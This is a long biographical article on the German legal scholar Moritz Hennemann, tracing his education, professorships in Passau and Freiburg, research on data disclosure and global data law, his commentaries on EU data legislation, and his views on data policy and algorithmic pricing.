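# Moritz Hennemann: career and views of a German data law scholar, from Passau to federal data protection commissioner

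## Education, legal practice and the path to a professorship, 2004–2020

Moritz Hennemann, born in 1985, is a German legal scholar who has headed Germany's federal authority for data protection and freedom of information since 1 October 2026. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected him that June by 391 votes to 122, with 77 abstentions (Dachwitz, 2026, *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*). He came to the office from a professorship in Freiburg. He held his first chair, whose title included data law, at the University of Passau in Bavaria from 2020 to 2023, and published the first of his commentaries on the EU's newer data legislation while there.

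Data protection law governs the handling of information about identifiable people. Data law is wider and also covers access to data and its use, sharing and trade, whether or not the data concern a person. In the EU, data protection law rests chiefly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The 2022 Data Governance Act covers the re-use of protected public-sector data, the donation of data for the common good, and data intermediaries, which are neutral services that connect data holders with potential users. The 2023 Data Act covers access to data from connected products, fair data contracts and switching between cloud providers. The 2024 AI Act sets duties for artificial intelligence according to risk. None of these four laws existed when Hennemann began his studies in 2004, and only the GDPR was in force when he qualified for a professorship in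 2019. His training was in private law, corporate law and media law.

### How a German law career runs

Students in Germany enter law straight from school and take two major examinations. The first comes after four or five years at university. Most of the mark comes from a state part, with papers in private, criminal and public law, and the rest from a specialisation that the university examines itself. Graduates then complete a traineeship of about two years, the *Referendariat*, in a civil court, a public prosecutor's office, an administrative authority and a law firm, with some placements of their own choice. The second state examination comes at the end, and those who pass may become judges, prosecutors or attorneys. Examiners mark strictly on an 18-point scale. Nine points counts as a distinction, and only a small minority of candidates reach the grade "gut" (good), which begins at 11.5.

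The academic route partly overlaps with legal training. A graduate with good marks typically works part-time as a professor's research assistant while writing a doctoral thesis. Those who want a chair, a full professorship with its own staff and a defined subject, then traditionally write a second major thesis for the *Habilitation*, after which the faculty authorises them to teach specified subjects. By convention, a faculty does not give its own candidate a first chair, so newly qualified scholars apply elsewhere. They often stand in for a vacant chair for a semester or two while the university completes its search. Law professors in Germany do not strictly need the second state examination, but most have it.

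### Heidelberg, Kraków, Freiburg and Oxford

Most of the public record of Hennemann's training comes from his own account in two CVs published by the University of Freiburg, the German *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) and the English *Curriculum Vitae*. The university's announcement of his election, *Prof. Dr Moritz Hennemann has been elected the new Federal Commissioner* (2026), lists the same main stages, but the press office may well have taken them from the CVs.

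Hennemann spent his last two school years in England at Hockerill Anglo-European College in Bishop's Stortford, where he took the International Baccalaureate in 2003. After military service he enrolled in law at Heidelberg in October 2004. From April to September 2006 he studied Polish private law on a certificate programme at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. At Heidelberg he specialised in civil procedure, and from early 2005 he worked as a student assistant to Werner Ebke, who held a chair at the university's institute for company and business law. The Studienstiftung, Germany's national scholarship foundation, supported him from 2005 until he finished. He passed the first examination in June 2009 with 11.82 points, a "gut" (good), and the Heidelberg faculty gave him an award for his results in the university's part of the exam.

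In September 2009 he moved to Freiburg as a part-time research assistant to Boris Paal at the university's Institute of Media and Information Law. This became his longest academic connection of these years. Hennemann returned to Paal's chair in 2016 and stayed until he moved to Passau, and by 2018 he was contributing to a commentary on the GDPR and the German Federal Data Protection Act that Paal co-edits. He first worked for Paal for about a year, then went to Lincoln College, Oxford, in September 2010 on a scholarship from the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer. There he studied for the Magister Juris, a one-year master's degree for lawyers trained outside the common law.

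Freiburg awarded him the doctorate in May 2011, two months before his Oxford course ended, with the highest mark, *summa cum laude*. He had started his assistant post only about twenty months earlier, and had spent the last eight or nine of those months in England studying for another degree. German law doctorates often take longer, even when the candidate isn't studying for a second degree.

### The doctoral thesis on copyright enforcement

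*Urheberrechtsdurchsetzung und Internet* (Hennemann, 2011) is about the enforcement of copyright on the internet. Nomos, in Baden-Baden, published the 390-page book in the year Hennemann received his doctorate.

German courts and legislators were struggling with online copyright infringement at the time. Copying a song or film cost nothing, very many people did it, and a rightholder who caught someone sharing a file usually saw only an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Since 2008, the German Copyright Act had let rightholders demand the customer's name from the internet provider, with a court's prior permission. Law firms used the names to send bulk warning letters demanding payment. France had gone further in 2009 with a law that let judges suspend repeat infringers' internet connections.

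Rightholders could also sue intermediaries under a German doctrine called *Störerhaftung*, roughly "liability of the interferer". A court could order a website host or the owner of an internet connection to stop someone else's infringement if the host or owner had contributed to it and had neglected a reasonable duty to check. The dispute was then over how much checking was reasonable, since looking for infringements requires a provider to watch its users.

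Both routes set a property right against somebody else's interest in privacy. The name behind an IP address is information about an identifiable person, so anyone who worked on online copyright enforcement around 2010 had to deal with data protection law, if only as a limit on what a rightholder could find out. This topic is therefore closer to Hennemann's later field than the two labels suggest. But a copyright lawyer starts with an owner who wants to keep others from using a work, whereas much of the EU's recent data legislation aims to make data more widely available.

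The thesis won a prize in April 2012 from the Dr. Georg F. Rössler Foundation, which belongs to the association of attorneys at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Only a few dozen attorneys may argue civil cases there, so the award for an "outstanding doctoral thesis" came from senior practitioners rather than his own faculty. The German Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property (GRUR) and the Freiburg Academic Society had already helped pay for printing.

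The University of Freiburg's *Publications* (2026), Hennemann's own list of his writings, includes four reviews of his published thesis. Manfred Rehbinder reviewed it for the copyright journal UFITA, and the journal's table of contents confirms this (UFITA, 2013). The longest review, at five pages, appeared in an intellectual property journal in 2012. Thomas Hoeren, a well-known German scholar of information law, wrote a notice for the online edition of a multimedia law journal, and an association of private broadcasters covered the book in its newsletter. Many printed law theses in Germany get no reviews, but this one found readers among specialists and in at least one affected industry.

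### Traineeship, Max Planck Institute and law firm

Hennemann began his traineeship in Hamburg in October 2011 while working part-time at the city's Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law. There he assisted Reinhard Zimmermann, a legal historian and comparative lawyer, with research on European private law, the study of what the contract and property rules of European countries have in common. In December 2011 he paused both for about four months to work full-time as a research assistant in Freshfields' corporate group in Frankfurt.

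During his traineeship he worked at the Hamburg public prosecutor's office, the Hamburg regional court and the city's interior authority. He then worked at the Federal Ministry of Economics in Berlin, the law firm Hengeler Mueller in Frankfurt and the German embassy in Pristina, Kosovo. None of these was a data protection authority, and the ministry and the embassy were his only experience of federal administration before 2026. He passed the second state examination in February 2014 with 12.15 points, again a "gut". In the last months of the traineeship he also taught a course on Anglo-American legal terminology at Freiburg.

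Two results at that level qualify a lawyer for almost any legal job in Germany, and Hennemann first chose practice. From September 2014 to March 2016, his only period as a practising attorney, he worked in Düsseldorf for Hengeler Mueller, a large German commercial firm which he already knew from his traineeship. He belonged to its corporate group, and in his German CV he gives his focus as company law and internal investigations, which companies commission to look into suspected wrongdoing by their own people. These investigations often involve searching employees' emails and files, which raises data protection questions, but he does not list data protection among his areas of work there.

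### Back to Freiburg, with a term at Harvard

In April 2016 he returned to Paal's chair as *Akademischer Rat auf Zeit*, a fixed-term post with civil-servant status that German universities commonly give to people working on a habilitation. He held the post until March 2020 and had administrative and staffing duties as well as research and teaching.

The projects he raised money for in this period show a private law scholar moving towards digital subjects. He and Paal won two six-month grants from the university's innovation fund. The first, in 2017, was for work on a coherent legal framework for participation, communication and public discourse in a digital society. The second, in 2018, was for a project on legal tech, meaning software that does or supports legal work. In 2017 he and Andreas Sattler also organised a two-day conference in Freiburg for young scholars of intellectual property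 and media law. GRUR, the publisher Nomos and Hennemann's former firm Hengeler Mueller paid for it, and the proceedings came out the same year with a title that mentioned both intangible goods and digitisation.

His teaching focused more on core private law. In 2018 he published a 189-page textbook that uses cases from the Federal Court of Justice to prepare students for the state examination. He and his colleague Jörg Domisch won the faculty's teaching award in July 2019 for a lecture on the same material. He also gave guest lectures that year on property law in Beijing in April and on German law at the University of Ghana in early autumn.

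Hennemann spent the autumn term of 2018 at Harvard Law School as a visiting researcher. He dates the start of the stay to August in his English CV and to September in his German one; the short biography on his institute's website, the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Moritz Hennemann, M. Jur. (Oxon.)*, gives only the term. His supervisor was Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar best known for *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), in which he argued that people connected through the internet can produce valuable information together, outside firms and without relying on property rights. His leading examples were free software and Wikipedia. Hennemann, by contrast, had written his doctorate on the enforcement of such rights. It is hard to tell how far Benkler influenced him during a stay of four or five months.

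From December 2018 to June 2020 he was also an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre on the law and politics of the internet. He worked full-time in Freiburg and then in Passau for nearly all of that time, so the affiliation did not mean he lived in Massachusetts. The University of Freiburg's staff page from his postdoctoral years, *Dr. Moritz Hennemann*, also lists the affiliation.

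### The habilitation of November 2019

The Freiburg faculty awarded him the habilitation in November 2019 with a thesis on contract law. The thesis won the faculty's Peter Schlechtriem Prize in 2020, and three law journals reviewed it. The habilitation authorised him to teach civil law, business law, data law, media law and information law. Data law, then still a new name for a field, was the most relevant of these to his next post.

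In October 2019, a month before his habilitation, Hennemann took leave from Freiburg to stand in for one semester as holder of the Chair of European and International Information and Data Law at Passau. The interim role ended in March 2020, and he took over the chair in his own right in April. He was 34 or 35, and it was just under eleven years after his first examination.

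## Professorships in Passau and Freiburg, the research centre and the editorships

### The Passau chair

After his semester as interim professor, Hennemann held the Passau chair until September 2023. His research there compared how different countries regulate the generation, use and trade of data, as he explained in a University of Passau profile. He also worked on contract law, since many digital interactions are based on contracts, often with several parties and sometimes with bots. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, who later preceded him as Federal Commissioner, had held the chair earlier.

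The head of the chair also ran the faculty's Research Centre for Law and Digitalisation (FREDI). It started in October 2017 with Bavarian state money, according to the University of Passau's *Research Center for Law and Digitalization*. Kai von Lewinski, a Passau professor of public law, was its acting head until Hennemann took over on 1 April 2020. In 2021 the Bavarian science ministry extended the funding to September 2024, after Hennemann led the university's renewal bid. The extension raised the number of research posts from one and a half to two.

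Its remit covered the legal and policy questions that digitalisation raises in any area of law. FREDI's *Zwei-Jahres-Bericht* (2022), an account of Hennemann's first two years, lists public lectures, most of them ten minutes long, on subjects from smart contracts to predictive policing. Politicians and officials spoke in another series. Andreas Scheuer, then federal transport minister, discussed mobility data in April 2021, and in June an official from the justice ministry explained the European Commission's new proposal for the AI Act. Between October 2021 and February 2022 the centre also held six panels on data protection in the Western Balkans, one for each country. Staff of the national data protection authorities spoke at four of them, so Hennemann had some contact with such authorities years before he headed one.

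At the university, he also chaired the examination board for the bachelor's degree in Legal Tech from July 2020 to March 2023. For ten months from June 2020, he belonged to a research training group on privacy and digitalisation, funded by the German Research Foundation, in which professors supervised doctoral students. He then sat on the board of the Passau International Centre for Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies (PICAIS) for two years from April 2021. From April to June 2023, he was an academic visitor at Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law. He gave a seminar there on comparative data law, one of more than eighty talks since 2010 listed in *Tagungen, Vorträge und Medien* (Hennemann, 2024).

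### Why people disclose their data

The best-documented research project of Hennemann's Passau years was "Vectors of Data Disclosure", a study of why people give away personal data. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) funded it with about 940,000 euros, according to the university's announcement, *For what reasons—and in what ways—do we divulge our data?* (Jordan, 2020). The project ran from January 2021 to March 2024. Hennemann led it with von Lewinski, Daniela Wawra (chair of English language and culture) and Thomas Widjaja (professor of business information systems).

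bidt's *Vectors of Data Disclosure* describes a model with five levels. At the first, a state decides how its law should protect personal data. The second is the country's culture, which influences the law and changes with it. The third is the law as it works in practice, which depends largely on enforcement. At the fourth level individuals form an impression of that practice, which may differ a good deal from what the legislature intended, and at the fifth they disclose their data or hold them back.

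Widjaja's group divided legal rules into those that protect people even if they do nothing, such as duties to keep data secure, and those that protect only people who use them, such as rights to refuse consent or demand deletion. The lawyers sorted each country's rules into these two types and ranked the countries by how strict the rules were. Wawra's group studied attitudes to privacy in each country, mostly from existing surveys, and worked with Widjaja's group to question about 100 experts per country.

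The team wrote reports on Brazil, China, Germany, Ghana, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The surveys and the legal ranking did not include Russia, and the ranking treated California separately from the rest of the US.

Hennemann presented the results in Berlin in January 2024. His slides with von Lewinski and colleagues, *Vektoren der Datenpreisgabe*, show that strict rules and strong enforcement did not reliably go together. The US had the weakest rules in the ranking but came near the top for enforcement, while Brazil had some of the strictest rules but came near the bottom for enforcement. The experts' impressions did not follow the written law either. On a scale where 4 was neutral, American and Chinese experts both gave 5.2 to the protection people have without doing anything themselves, and German experts gave it 4.7. Experts in different countries may expect different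 things of their law, so the scores are hard to compare.

By January 2024 the team also had early results from a separate survey of ordinary users, with 203 respondents in Germany and 202 in Japan. People who felt protected by the law worried less about privacy, and those who worried less were mostly more willing to disclose data, although worry made almost no difference for online shopping in Japan. Hennemann and colleagues concluded that guaranteed protection can lead people to share more. If that holds, a legislature that wants more data in use has a reason to keep protection strong. But the evidence came from a single survey in two countries, and it can't show that feeling protected made people more willing to share.

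Overall, the project found that the written law does not directly determine what individuals disclose. Law, culture and personal decision-making all play a part, and bidt does not estimate how much each contributes. That makes it harder to turn the finding into the recommendations for regulators and businesses that Hennemann had promised at the start.

The legal ranking was also a weak basis for such advice. Its author, the Passau research assistant Peer Sonnenberg, offered it only as an input for other disciplines' research and did not intend it to support recommendations. In *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws*, Sonnenberg (2024) explains that comparative lawyers usually reject scoring legal systems as higher or lower, because written rules have no common scale. He took some inspiration from the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which ranked countries by their business regulation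 until the bank stopped them in 2021 over data irregularities and flawed methods.

### The Global Data Law conferences and maps

Hennemann's other large project at FREDI was a series of three conferences called Global Data Law. He said in a press release by Haimerl (2021) that he wanted "to create a platform" for looking at data law and policy worldwide. The first conference, in Passau in September 2021, compared the data strategies (government plans for how data should be used and shared) of the EU, Germany, the US, China and African states.

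The second conference took place in Accra in September 2022, with the University of Ghana School of Law as partner, and dealt with African data protection laws. Hennemann organised it with Patricia Boshe, FREDI's own specialist in the field, and two Ghanaian colleagues, Raymond Atuguba and Sena Dei-Tutu. He worked with Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition on the third, which dealt with comparative data law. It took place in Munich in December 2023, two months after Hennemann had left Passau.

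The maps had a similar purpose. *Mapping Global Data Law* (Hennemann, Lienemann and Spirkl 2022) shows data protection legislation continent by continent, and FREDI also put an interactive world map online. Readers can use the maps to see which countries have a data protection statute before looking for the text. Sonnenberg used the Passau website in March 2024 for his count of 143 countries with some kind of privacy legislation and another 18 that were considering drafts. Such maps show only that a law exists, and the Vectors project had found that this may reveal little about enforcement. The 2022 set was labelled "Part I", but Hennemann's list of works up to January 2026, published by the University of Freiburg, contains no second part.

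### Edited books and a book series

Most of the books he edited in these years came out of the conferences. *Global Data Strategies* (2023), a 189-page handbook, followed the Passau meeting and is the only one he edited alone. He wrote the introduction and two chapters with co-authors, one on what a data strategy should achieve and the other on how international companies comply with data rules and set their own standards. *African Data Protection Laws* (2024), which he edited with Boshe, Atuguba and Dei-Tutu, came out of the Accra conference and covers regulation, practice and policy. Springer published the Munich papers in *Comparative Data Law* (Drexl and Hennemann, 2025).

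*Data Disclosure* (2023) belongs to the Vectors project. Hennemann edited it with the three other project leaders after a conference in Munich in June 2022. Its chapters cover law, information systems and cultural differences. One, by von Lewinski, is about conflicts between the data protection laws of two countries.

Since 2022 Hennemann has also edited De Gruyter's series "Global and Comparative Data Law" with Lea Katharina Kumkar, Linda Kuschel and Björn Steinrötter. The series publishes monographs and conference proceedings. He and five colleagues from Passau's Institute for Law of the Digital Society also compiled *Digitalrecht* (2023), a 1,444-page collection of statutes on digital matters with short introductions.

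He does not appear to edit a journal, as his CVs and list of works include no such role. He sat on the advisory board of *Juristische Schulung*, a training journal for law students and trainees, from April 2019 to March 2024, and wrote a guest editorial for a journal on digitalisation and law in 2022.

### The commentaries

German lawyers who need to know what a provision means usually look first in a commentary, a reference work that goes through a statute article by article. For each article, the author explains its history, its purpose and each of its terms, reports what courts have decided and says which of the competing readings is better. Numbered paragraphs make commentaries easy to cite. Attorneys and judges quote them in pleadings and judgments, though no court has to follow them.

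When a law is new, there are hardly any judgments on it, so commentators have to suggest what an unclear term should mean before any court has ruled on it. Companies and authorities may act on that suggestion for years. For an EU regulation, the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the term means.

Hennemann and Specht-Riemenschneider published their 718-page commentary on the Data Governance Act in 2023, the year the act began to apply. They wrote the introduction together, and Hennemann covered Articles 16 to 38, which include the rules on donating data for the common good. His list of works includes seven reviews of the commentary. A 558-page English edition, dated 2025, made it accessible to lawyers in other member states, who have to apply the same regulation but may not read German.

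The second German edition, of 2025, added the Data Act and doubled the length to 1,456 pages. Hennemann lists the first edition as a jointly written book and this one as an edited volume. The two editors divided the articles among a larger group, as is common with German commentaries. Von Lewinski, for example, covered the Data Act's rules on public bodies' access to data in emergencies. Hennemann kept his part on the Data Governance Act and wrote a new introduction of more than sixty pages. He and the American-based lawyer Lothar Determann wrote on Article 13 of the Data Act, which deals with unfair terms that one company imposes on another in a data contract. The two editors plan an English commentary on the Data Act for 2027.

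He has also continued to write for the GDPR commentary that Boris Paal co-edits. He covers Articles 12 to 14, on the duty to tell people what happens to their data. He shared this work with Paal in the 2018 and 2021 editions and did it alone for the 2025 edition.

### Return to Freiburg and a part-time judgeship

In October 2023 Hennemann returned to the University of Freiburg as a professor, after holding his first chair elsewhere. His Freiburg chair covered private law with information law, media law and internet law. He also became a director of his old institute, the Institute of Media and Information Law. His title no longer included "data law", but he continued working on the commentaries and the Vectors project, which had six months left. In February 2024 he joined the board of Freiburg's Centre for Security and Society.

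From November 2025 Hennemann was also a part-time judge in the tenth civil division of the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe. Higher regional courts mainly hear appeals from the regional courts, and German law allows law professors to sit on them alongside their university work. This was his first experience of deciding cases apart from his traineeship. Eleven months after joining the court, he took over the federal data protection authority, whose decisions companies and public bodies can challenge in court.

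## How his research moved from copyright to data and AI regulation

Hennemann moved from copyright to data law gradually. He published his first articles on the GDPR, covering the right to erasure, data portability and online archives, in 2016 and early 2017, more than a year before the regulation applied. In 2018 he was still writing on copyright. German lawmakers had just freed internet access providers from most of their *Störerhaftung*, the liability for other people's infringements, and had given rightholders a claim to website blocking. Copyright law had long raised the question of how far a company must answer for harm it did not itself decide on, and Hennemann soon took it up again for artificial intelligence.

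### Public opinion and big data

In 2017 Hennemann and Boris Paal published two articles on how people form opinions online. One covered algorithms, fake news and social bots (accounts run by software that poses as a person). German media law has long been designed to keep any single company from dominating public opinion, and for television it relied on licences and a limit on audience share. These tools didn't suit social networks, which needed no licence and had no programmes of their own, although their software determined which posts reached whom. In the title of the longer article, Hennemann and Paal called for a legal framework in proportion to the danger, and Hennemann later set almost the same standard for data policy as a whole.

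A short study followed in 2018 for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. Its title asks whether duties for social networks endanger freedom of speech. Germany had recently passed a law requiring large networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours.

Hennemann and Paal also wrote about the economic side of data, in an article on big data (2017) and a 101-page study on data and competition law (2018), both listed by the University of Freiburg. Competition authorities usually judge market power by prices and market shares, but a search engine charges its users nothing and may still hold data that no newcomer can match. Germany amended its Cartel Act in 2017 to address this, so a free service can now form a market, and the authorities must consider a company's access to data when they assess its market power.

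### Prices that align without an agreement

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wettbewerbsrecht* (2018), Hennemann thought that this amendment had left German competition law largely ready for AI, but he wanted an "update" in how lawyers interpret the rules, above all for tacit collusion.

EU law bans both agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. A petrol station that simply copies the price of the station across the road breaks no rule, even if both end up charging high prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. This gap mattered less when people set prices by hand, because one seller was usually tempted to undercut the others.

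Pricing software can weaken a shop's incentive to undercut its rival, as an example with invented figures shows. Two online shops buy the same headphones for €60 a pair. Together they have 100 customers a day, who choose the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match. At €80, each shop sells 50 pairs and earns €1,000 a day. A shop that cuts its price to €75 sells all 100 pairs and earns €1,500 a day, until the other shop matches the price and both earn €750. If the rival takes a week to respond, the first shop earns an extra €3,500. If the rival's software responds within a minute, the first shop earns only about 35 cents extra, and from then on each shop earns €250 a day less than before.

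A program that learns by trial and error can discover this without instructions. It tries lower prices, finds them less profitable and stays at €80. Customers pay what a cartel might have charged, but the shops never communicated, and their owners may not know why the price doesn't fall. Real markets have more sellers and less uniform goods, which makes this outcome harder to reach.

In 2018 much of this was speculation, and Hennemann wrote that any statement about AI and its effects could only be temporary. Economic research has since moved closer to his view. *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, a 2025 Cambridge University Press chapter that shares its title with the English version of his article, points to newer economic models in which pricing algorithms learn on their own to charge above the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article on corporate accountability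 under the EU's cartel ban, adds that the word "collusion" is legally misleading because it suggests that liability requires a consciously accepted agreement.

If nobody agreed to anything, it is unclear whom the authorities should fine. Strict liability would resolve this by making a company answer for its software whether or not it was at fault, but Hennemann feared that it would hold back innovation. He discussed a limited liability instead, modelled on the rules for intermediaries in tort, unfair competition and intellectual property law. He knew this kind of rule from *Störerhaftung*, which includes a reasonable duty to check. By analogy, the two shops would be fined only if they had failed to supervise their software reasonably. He also considered how treating autonomous systems as legal persons would affect liability.

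The analogy has a weak point, because there may be nobody to report collusive pricing. In copyright, a rightholder finds the infringement and notifies the host, which then has to act. A customer who pays €80 for headphones cannot tell that the price should be lower. Brambilla (2026), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, goes further than Hennemann and proposes strict product liability for collusive algorithms, limits on their design, mandatory audits and compliance certificates. Brambilla expects that, without such measures, firms will exploit the unclear law at consumers' expense. Audits would not depend on a complaint, but they would also burden companies whose software does no harm.

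Hennemann's English version is the last chapter of Wischmeyer and Rademacher (2020), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The editors present AI regulation as a matter for the whole legal system, not a specialised branch. Hennemann's chapter fits this approach because it mainly examines how existing competition law handles AI.

### Personalised offers and contracts with machines

Meanwhile, he was working on contracts. After a 2017 article on personalised media services, he published one in 2019 on personalised offers more generally and the need to regulate them. A shop that knows a customer's habits can decide which goods to show that person, and possibly at what price, before they agree on anything. Contract law has traditionally dealt more with the agreement than with this earlier stage, and data protection law covers the use of the customer's data but not whether the bargain is fair.

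His habilitation thesis, *Interaktion und Partizipation* (Hennemann, 2020), starts from the traditional model of German contract law, in which two people each declare their will and only they are bound. He sees three developments that strain this model. Online platforms help to shape the contracts between their users. Technologies such as blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep jointly, let people organise exchanges without a middleman. Software such as bidding bots increasingly acts on its own instead of assisting the parties. He calls the resulting ties "systemic" because whether and how someone is bound now depends on others besides the two parties.

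One of his examples is a garden watering system that works through an app. The buyer has a contract with the shop, but if a different company runs the server and shuts it down, the system is of little use. On the traditional view, the buyer may have no contractual claim against that company.

Lawyers usually treat an automatic order as the declaration of the person who set up the program. That works less well if autonomous software has learned for itself what to order, since the person could not have foreseen the result. Hennemann tests the rules on Amazon's Echo and Google's voice assistant and considers several reforms. The software could count as a kind of representative or as a helper in concluding the contract, or the law could recognise its output as a new type of declaration. He also examines legal personality for such systems and certificates for autonomous agents.

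Hennemann acknowledged that most German scholars saw no need for fundamental change. He cites Thomas Riehm, later a colleague in Passau, among those who held this view on autonomous agents. The Civil Code has accommodated much new technology since 1900, and courts can often reach a third party through interpretation or existing rules on contracts that protect outsiders. Michael Grünberger took the opposite view and had written that private law scholars were becoming victims of their own two-party model. He later reviewed Hennemann's thesis at length in the same journal. Hennemann's position was closer to Grünberger's, but he did not want to give up the two-party principle lightly, and he wondered whether his book was only a small bucket of water for the fire of digitalisation.

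In 2021 he turned to contracts for data in an article on "data licence agreements". The term "licence" comes from copyright, but German law recognises no ownership of data as such. A data holder can control the data only by restricting access and by making contracts about their use. His knowledge of copyright and contract law therefore became directly useful for data law.

### Why other countries adopt GDPR-like laws

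By January 2020, shortly before he took over the Passau chair, Hennemann had finished a long article on the spread of European data protection law. *Wettbewerb der Datenschutzrechtsordnungen* (Hennemann, 2020) treats the world's data protection laws as competitors and explains why the EU's were winning. Part of the explanation is what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". The EU market is so large that many international companies follow EU rules everywhere, because one standard is cheaper than several.

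Hennemann also points to the legal tools in the GDPR itself. The regulation covers many companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and it restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. A country can escape most of the transfer restrictions if the European Commission decides that its data protection is adequate. Its businesses therefore have a strong interest in such a decision, which gives the EU leverage in trade negotiations. Japan, for example, received its adequacy decision in January 2019, about a week before its trade agreement with the EU took effect.

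Hennemann warned the EU against "abusing" its position by pressing other countries to copy much of the GDPR. A country that has copied a law may find it hard to change course later, and the world loses the chance to learn whether a different approach would have worked better. He wanted lawyers to compare what foreign rules achieve in their own setting before judging them by how closely they resemble the GDPR.

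Peter Schaar, one of Hennemann's predecessors as Federal Commissioner, judged the same development more favourably. In *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, he saw the GDPR as confirmed as a new worldwide "gold standard" after several countries outside Europe passed laws modelled on it. A common standard lets people keep similar rights when their data cross a border and gives companies fewer systems to learn. But as with FREDI's maps, the existence of a statute is little evidence of how well it works in practice. Hennemann's concern gained force in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, because countries that had copied the earlier text would have to decide whether to follow.

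He continued the comparison in several works on Africa, including an article with Patricia Boshe and Ricarda von Meding (2021) and a study of North African laws with Boshe (2022).

### The case for "data realpolitik"

In June 2022, Hennemann and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider called for a "Datenrealpolitik" in a newspaper article. That November, he developed the idea into an eight-page programme, *Datenrealpolitik* (Hennemann 2022). He observes that data flows are now normal and often wanted, and concludes that policy should balance the interests involved in a way that encourages innovation and responds in proportion to the risks.

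He welcomed the Commission's plan for European data spaces, in which organisations in a sector such as health or agriculture share data under common rules. He thought the EU was right to shift its emphasis towards using data, personal or not. He preferred decentralised structures with trustees to one central store, and wanted compatible formats and simple interfaces. He also hoped habits would change, so that someone who uses a navigation app might think of giving the data to traffic research, and a company might ask whether it could sell data that it merely stores. Data can be reused in this way because one person's use doesn't exhaust them.

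Hennemann's central argument in the paper is that no goal of data policy can be achieved without losses elsewhere, and that politicians should openly admit this. Researchers who want more and better data may not get them if every participant must consent to a precisely defined purpose. Costly rules can help large companies, which can afford the lawyers. If the law treats all information as personal, it turns much of ordinary human contact into a legal matter. Likewise, he argues, anyone who wants the state to have access to company data must explain the economic effects.

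At the time he considered a reform of the GDPR "simply unrealistic" because nobody seemed to want to reopen the debate, although he thought a realistic look at it was needed. He expected quieter changes instead, for example through support for data donations or the design of the European health data space. He also hoped that the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, would interpret the regulation in a more modern way in its guidelines. Guidelines are quicker than legislation, but they come from authorities rather than an elected parliament, and the Court of Justice can reject their interpretation.

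Some of his proposals would add rules. The draft Data Act had no special rules on unfair terms in data contracts between companies and consumers, and he wanted member states to consider adding them. Such rules would make clear which uses of a customer's data a company may write into its standard terms. He also raised the idea of a negative list of countries to which data flows could be cut off under certain conditions, whereas the EU's existing adequacy decisions identify countries it trusts. But he thought the hurdles to data transfers could be too high for liberal democracies, and he was open to adjusting EU standards of protection in the medium term.

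Specht-Riemenschneider, by then Federal Commissioner, and her aide Ruben Schneider later put the emphasis differently in a chapter in von Lewinski, Schröder and Barczak (2025), *Datenrecht im Ausnahmefall*. They describe data protection as a way to enable and secure the use of data, because it creates trust, and point out that the GDPR's first article also protects the free movement of personal data. They criticise the GDPR's vague terms and its neglect of behavioural research, and they are close to Hennemann on consent. But they defend the broad principles as necessary for a fair balance between fundamental rights. The early user survey from Hennemann's own Vectors project gives them some support, since it linked feeling protected with willingness to share. Trust does not remove every conflict, however, because a medical researcher who cannot say in advance what a data set will be used for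 still has a problem with specific consent, even if the patients trust the hospital.

### Data intermediaries, the Data Act and the choice of authority

The Data Governance Act was the first test of whether regulation can create that trust. Many companies hesitate to share data because they fear the recipient will use it for its own business. The act therefore requires data intermediaries to stay neutral. They may not exploit the data that passes through their service, and they must run the service through a separate legal entity. These rules are meant to encourage companies to share data voluntarily.

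Hennemann and Lukas von Ditfurth questioned this idea in the title of their 2022 article, asking whether regulation can produce trust. Hennemann cites the article for "weighty" doubts, some of them economic. One obvious difficulty is that the duties raise costs and rule out some sources of income in a market that barely exists. A neutral intermediary also won't help much if companies withhold data for reasons other than a lack of trust, such as staying ahead of competitors. Hennemann praised the act for considering business, donations and the common good together, but left open whether the incentives would be strong enough in practice.

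The Data Act lets a farmer, for example, demand the data from a connected tractor and pass them to an independent repair shop. Hennemann and Björn Steinrötter asked in 2022 whether the draft would become the foundation of EU data economy law. When they wrote about the final act in 2024, their title referred to new instruments and "old frictions". Hennemann had pointed out one source of friction in *Datenrealpolitik*. The new acts are meant to promote the use of data but leave the GDPR in place. If an employee drives the tractor, some of the data may be personal, and the farmer then also needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Hennemann also doubted whether the new access rights and the intermediaries would work together in practice.

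Each member state could choose which authorities would supervise the new rules. Hennemann, who became head of Germany's federal data protection authority four years later, accepted that data protection authorities might oversee donations of personal data, but thought the arguments against giving them the other rules to supervise were stronger. Germany has a federal authority and at least one in each of its sixteen states, and he feared that established institutional habits would stifle the new momentum towards data use. For the data economy he suggested the Federal Cartel Office or a new body. The Cartel Office had relevant experience, because in 2019 it had restricted how Facebook combined its users' data. But a competition authority looks mainly at markets, and many data sets mix personal and other information, so it would have to consult the data protection authorities anyway.

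### Recent work on emergencies, trade and AI

His 342-page textbook *Datenrecht* (2025) presents data law to students as a subject in its own right. One chapter covers comparative law, the harmonisation of data rules, and the competition between legal systems that he had described in 2020. A volume on GDPR reform is due to reprint the chapter.

"Blue Lights and Tow Trucks on the Data Motorway", the essay on data law in emergencies, also dates from 2025. It came out of FREDI's closing conference in Passau in November 2024, which dealt with the power of public bodies under the Data Act to demand data from companies in an exceptional need, such as a flood or a pandemic. In the foreword to the conference volume, von Lewinski and colleagues write that Hennemann's part was to place this power within data law as a whole. The power is a hard case for his approach, which otherwise relies mostly on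 voluntary sharing.

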